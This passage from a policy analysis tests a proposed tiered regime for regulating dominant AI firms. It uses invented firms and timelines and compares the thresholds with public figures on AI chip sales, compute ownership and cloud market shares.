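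| 14 November, year 2 | The agency orders access to Firm A's model and search data, but not to its chips | Firm A has two months to comply |
| 28 November, year 2 | Firm A appeals and asks for a suspension | The court has three weeks to rule on the suspension |
| 19 December, year 2 | The court suspends the data duty only | Firm A must still open the model |
| 14 January, year 3 | Rivals get access to the model | The trustee starts testing the service |
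| 30 June, year 3 | The court upholds the whole order | Data sharing starts a month later |
| 28 February, year 4 | Firm A has a third score below 2,400 | The access duties end, but existing contracts run for another year |

Firm A's strongest objection is that the score should count the chips it controls instead of those it owns. This would take 5 percentage points off its computing share and 100 points off every score, so the readings of 3,000, 3,100 and 3,200 would become 2,900, 3,000 and 3,100. Only two of the four readings would then reach the threshold, and the presumption would fail. The measurement body rejects the argument because the published rules assign chips on leases of under two years to their owner, and all the leases at issue run for one year.

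The agency also accepts Firm A's argument that rivals can rent chips from other cloud companies, so it leaves chips out of the order.

Firm A could also complain that its one good quarter in year 1 counted against it a year later. Requiring three high readings in a row would have delayed the notice from 31 August to 30 November, but it would also have let a firm defeat the rule by arranging one dip.

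The fall in year 3 assumes that access works well and customers leave quickly, but real shares can move much more slowly. Amazon's share of the world cloud market fell by three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). At that pace, Firm A would need about two years and eight months to fall from 3,200 points to 2,400. If it settled at 2,800, it would stay in tier 3, even though the same score had earlier kept it in tier 2.

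### A firm that dominates one input

In another invented market, Firm B owns 90 per cent of AI computing capacity and has no other AI business, so it scores 1,800 points. Judged on the average alone, it would still only be filing reports at the end of year 3. Even a complete monopoly of computing capacity would score only 2,000, so no firm could reach tier 3 through one input.

A single-indicator rule corrects this. Suppose a firm enters tier 2 with a 40 per cent share of any listed input and tier 3 with a 60 per cent share, and its duties cover only that input. The persistence rules stay the same. To guard against measurement errors, tier 3 also requires a second, independent count, such as one based on chip makers' delivery records.

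Firm B's third reading of 90 per cent would appear on 30 November of year 1. Firm B would have until 14 January of year 2 to object, and the agency would have to decide by 13 February. By 13 April, about 15 months after the ladder took effect, Firm B would have to offer capacity on regulated terms.

Real companies come close to Firm B. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. But the ladder's five indicators don't include chip design or manufacture. TSMC could score close to zero, and the single-indicator rule would not cover it either unless the law listed chip manufacture as an input. That rule therefore needs a longer list than the average does.

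The law also has to specify the unit of measurement and the territory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of total AI computing power, which is lower than its share of sales by value. In China, Nvidia shipped 55 per cent of AI accelerator cards in 2025, according to IDC research reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. With a threshold of 60 per cent, Nvidia would face access duties if the law measured total computing power or sales by value, but not if it measured cards shipped in China.

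### Checking the scale against real figures

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) has the best public estimates of who owns computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates who uses it. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) gives Synergy Research Group's latest cloud market shares.

| Measure | Date | Largest shares | Source |
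|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip sales by value | Q1 2026 | Nvidia 83% | Stead and Hobbs |
| AI computing capacity owned | End of 2025 | Google about 25%, Meta about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI computing capacity used | End of 2025 | OpenAI 10–15% | Epoch AI |
| Cloud services, world | Q3 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | TelecomTV |
| Cloud services, Europe | Reported in late 2026 | Amazon 30%, Microsoft 25% | TechRadar |

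Google's share of computing capacity would give it 500 points. It would need to average about 19 per cent on the other four indicators to reach tier 2, and about 31 per cent to reach tier 3. It therefore seems that the largest real companies could reach the lower tiers, though nobody can calculate Google's full score from public data.

Measuring the capacity a company owns gives very different results from measuring the capacity it uses. OpenAI rents nearly all of its chips, so it would score almost nothing on ownership, but it used more than a tenth of the world's operating capacity. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of its rival xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, so under an ownership measure, chips that Anthropic uses would be counted as xAI's.

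Estimates of ownership also conflict. Stead and Hobbs put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at over two thirds. That looks too high beside Epoch AI's estimate that those three, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 per cent at the end of 2025, since subtracting Meta's 10 per cent leaves about 61 per cent for the other four. Both estimates can be right only if Stead and Hobbs mean something broader than ownership.

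Real cloud market shares can be used to test the exit rule. Microsoft held 20 per cent of the world market in the second quarter of 2025, then 21 and 20 per cent in the first two quarters of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). Its share fell to 19 per cent in the third quarter. With a threshold of 20 per cent and no lower exit level, a regulator would have had to start releasing Microsoft from its duties because of a one-point drop, which may be partly rounding. With an exit level of 16 per cent, Microsoft would have stayed in the tier.

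The choice of territory matters here too. Using the third-quarter shares of the eight largest providers, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the world cloud market is about

26² + 19² + 16² + 4² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 2² = 1,342,

and the many small providers would add little. In Europe, Amazon and Microsoft alone contribute 30² + 25² = 1,525.

### What the public cannot see

| Indicator | What is public | What is missing |
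|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Estimates for the largest owners and users | Each customer's purchases, and most leases |
| Users | Companies' own announcements | A common definition of a user |
| Business revenue | Company accounts | AI revenue separated from other products |
| Government supply | Scattered contracts | A total for each supplier |
| Frontier capability | Test results for released models | Results for unreleased models |

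Computing capacity has the best data, but much of it is still guesswork. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers provide about half of its data centre revenue, but Epoch AI has to use analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that chip companies do not consistently disclose exact sales, and most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* can label the owners of a significant minority of the world's capacity only as "Other".

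Use is harder still to measure. OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory that has disclosed its capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimate of Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 equivalents. That is 6 to 16 per cent of the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide, a difference of almost 200 points in the score.

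The total is uncertain too. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by then, but Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. OpenAI's 1.7 million would be 8.5 per cent of the chips sold, but 14 per cent of those running if only 12 million were. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also calls it debatable whether a laboratory's total should include chips that its cloud partners use to run its models for their own customers.

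A firm near a threshold could exploit each of these uncertainties. Public estimates are good enough to decide which firms should file reports, but the upper tiers need audited figures and counting rules that the law sets in advance.

### The ladder's clock and real cases

Firm A opened its model to rivals four and a half months after it received notice. The EU's case on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services has been much slower, although the Dutch competition authority is helping the Commission. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported in early October that the Commission planned to designate both services the next month, but November ended without a decision. Even if the Commission designated them in mid-December, the duties would begin about 19 months after the case opened. In the US search case against Google, about 59 months passed between the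 complaint and the first remedy decision.

Those delays matter because shares can grow in the meantime. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world total tripled. A firm that kept up that difference would multiply its share by 4/3 each year, so a share of 20 per cent would become

20 × (4/3)^(m/12)

per cent after m months.

| Procedure | Months | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|
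| Illustrative ladder, from notice to access | 4.5 | 22% |
| Illustrative ladder, from the start of year 2 to access | 12.5 | 27% |
| EU cloud case, if the decision came in mid-December 2026 | 19 | 32% |
| US search case, from complaint to remedy decision | 59 | 82% |

No firm is likely to keep growing this fast for five years. Epoch AI makes a similar calculation for OpenAI and Anthropic together and calls it naive. But the table shows why a procedure that was tolerable for search engines could be too slow for AI.

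The comparison also overstates the ladder's advantage. The ladder's deadlines are invented, and real deadlines can slip, as the Commission's have. The American court had to decide whether Google broke the law, which officials using the ladder don't have to do. Most of the time saved comes from defining a powerful position in advance, so that officials only have to check a number. The second row, which includes the time needed to measure Firm A, is the fairer comparison with the EU case.

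### Signs that it is failing

Firms may bunch just below a threshold, as banks do at year-end. Suppose that over several years the measurement body records 15 scores within 200 points of 2,000, and 12 of them are below it. If scores were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of 12 or more falling below would be less than 2 per cent. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because one firm's successive scores tend to be alike and there are few firms to compare. The result should therefore prompt an audit, not a penalty. Auditors would look for leases that lapse shortly before a reporting date and for capacity in affiliates.

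If no case ever leaves the lowest tier, the market may be competitive, or the thresholds may be too high. The European Commission's cloud case is a warning that thresholds can be too high, because neither service met the numerical thresholds. An outside reviewer could compare the scores with independent evidence, such as customers' attempts to switch supplier and the findings of competition authorities. The reviewer should also check for firms that qualified for a higher tier but never received a notice.

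Lobbying may raise a threshold or, less visibly, change the method of counting. Raising the entry level for tier 3 from 3,000 to 3,300 would have kept Firm A out, because its score peaked at 3,200. Counting leased chips as the tenant's would also have kept Firm A out in the notice of 31 August, without changing any threshold. Before either change takes effect, the measurement body should recalculate the past three years of scores under the new rule and publish which firms would have changed tier and who asked for the change. A firm already in a tier should stay there under the old rule until its next scheduled review.

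Duties may also outlast the power that justified them, because a firm's score can settle between a tier's exit and entry levels. Each year the measurement body should list every firm that has spent more than two years in that range. For each one, the agency would then have to lift the duties or publish evidence that rivals still depend on the firm. For Firm A, that evidence could be how many rivals still used its model and how long each would need to switch to another.
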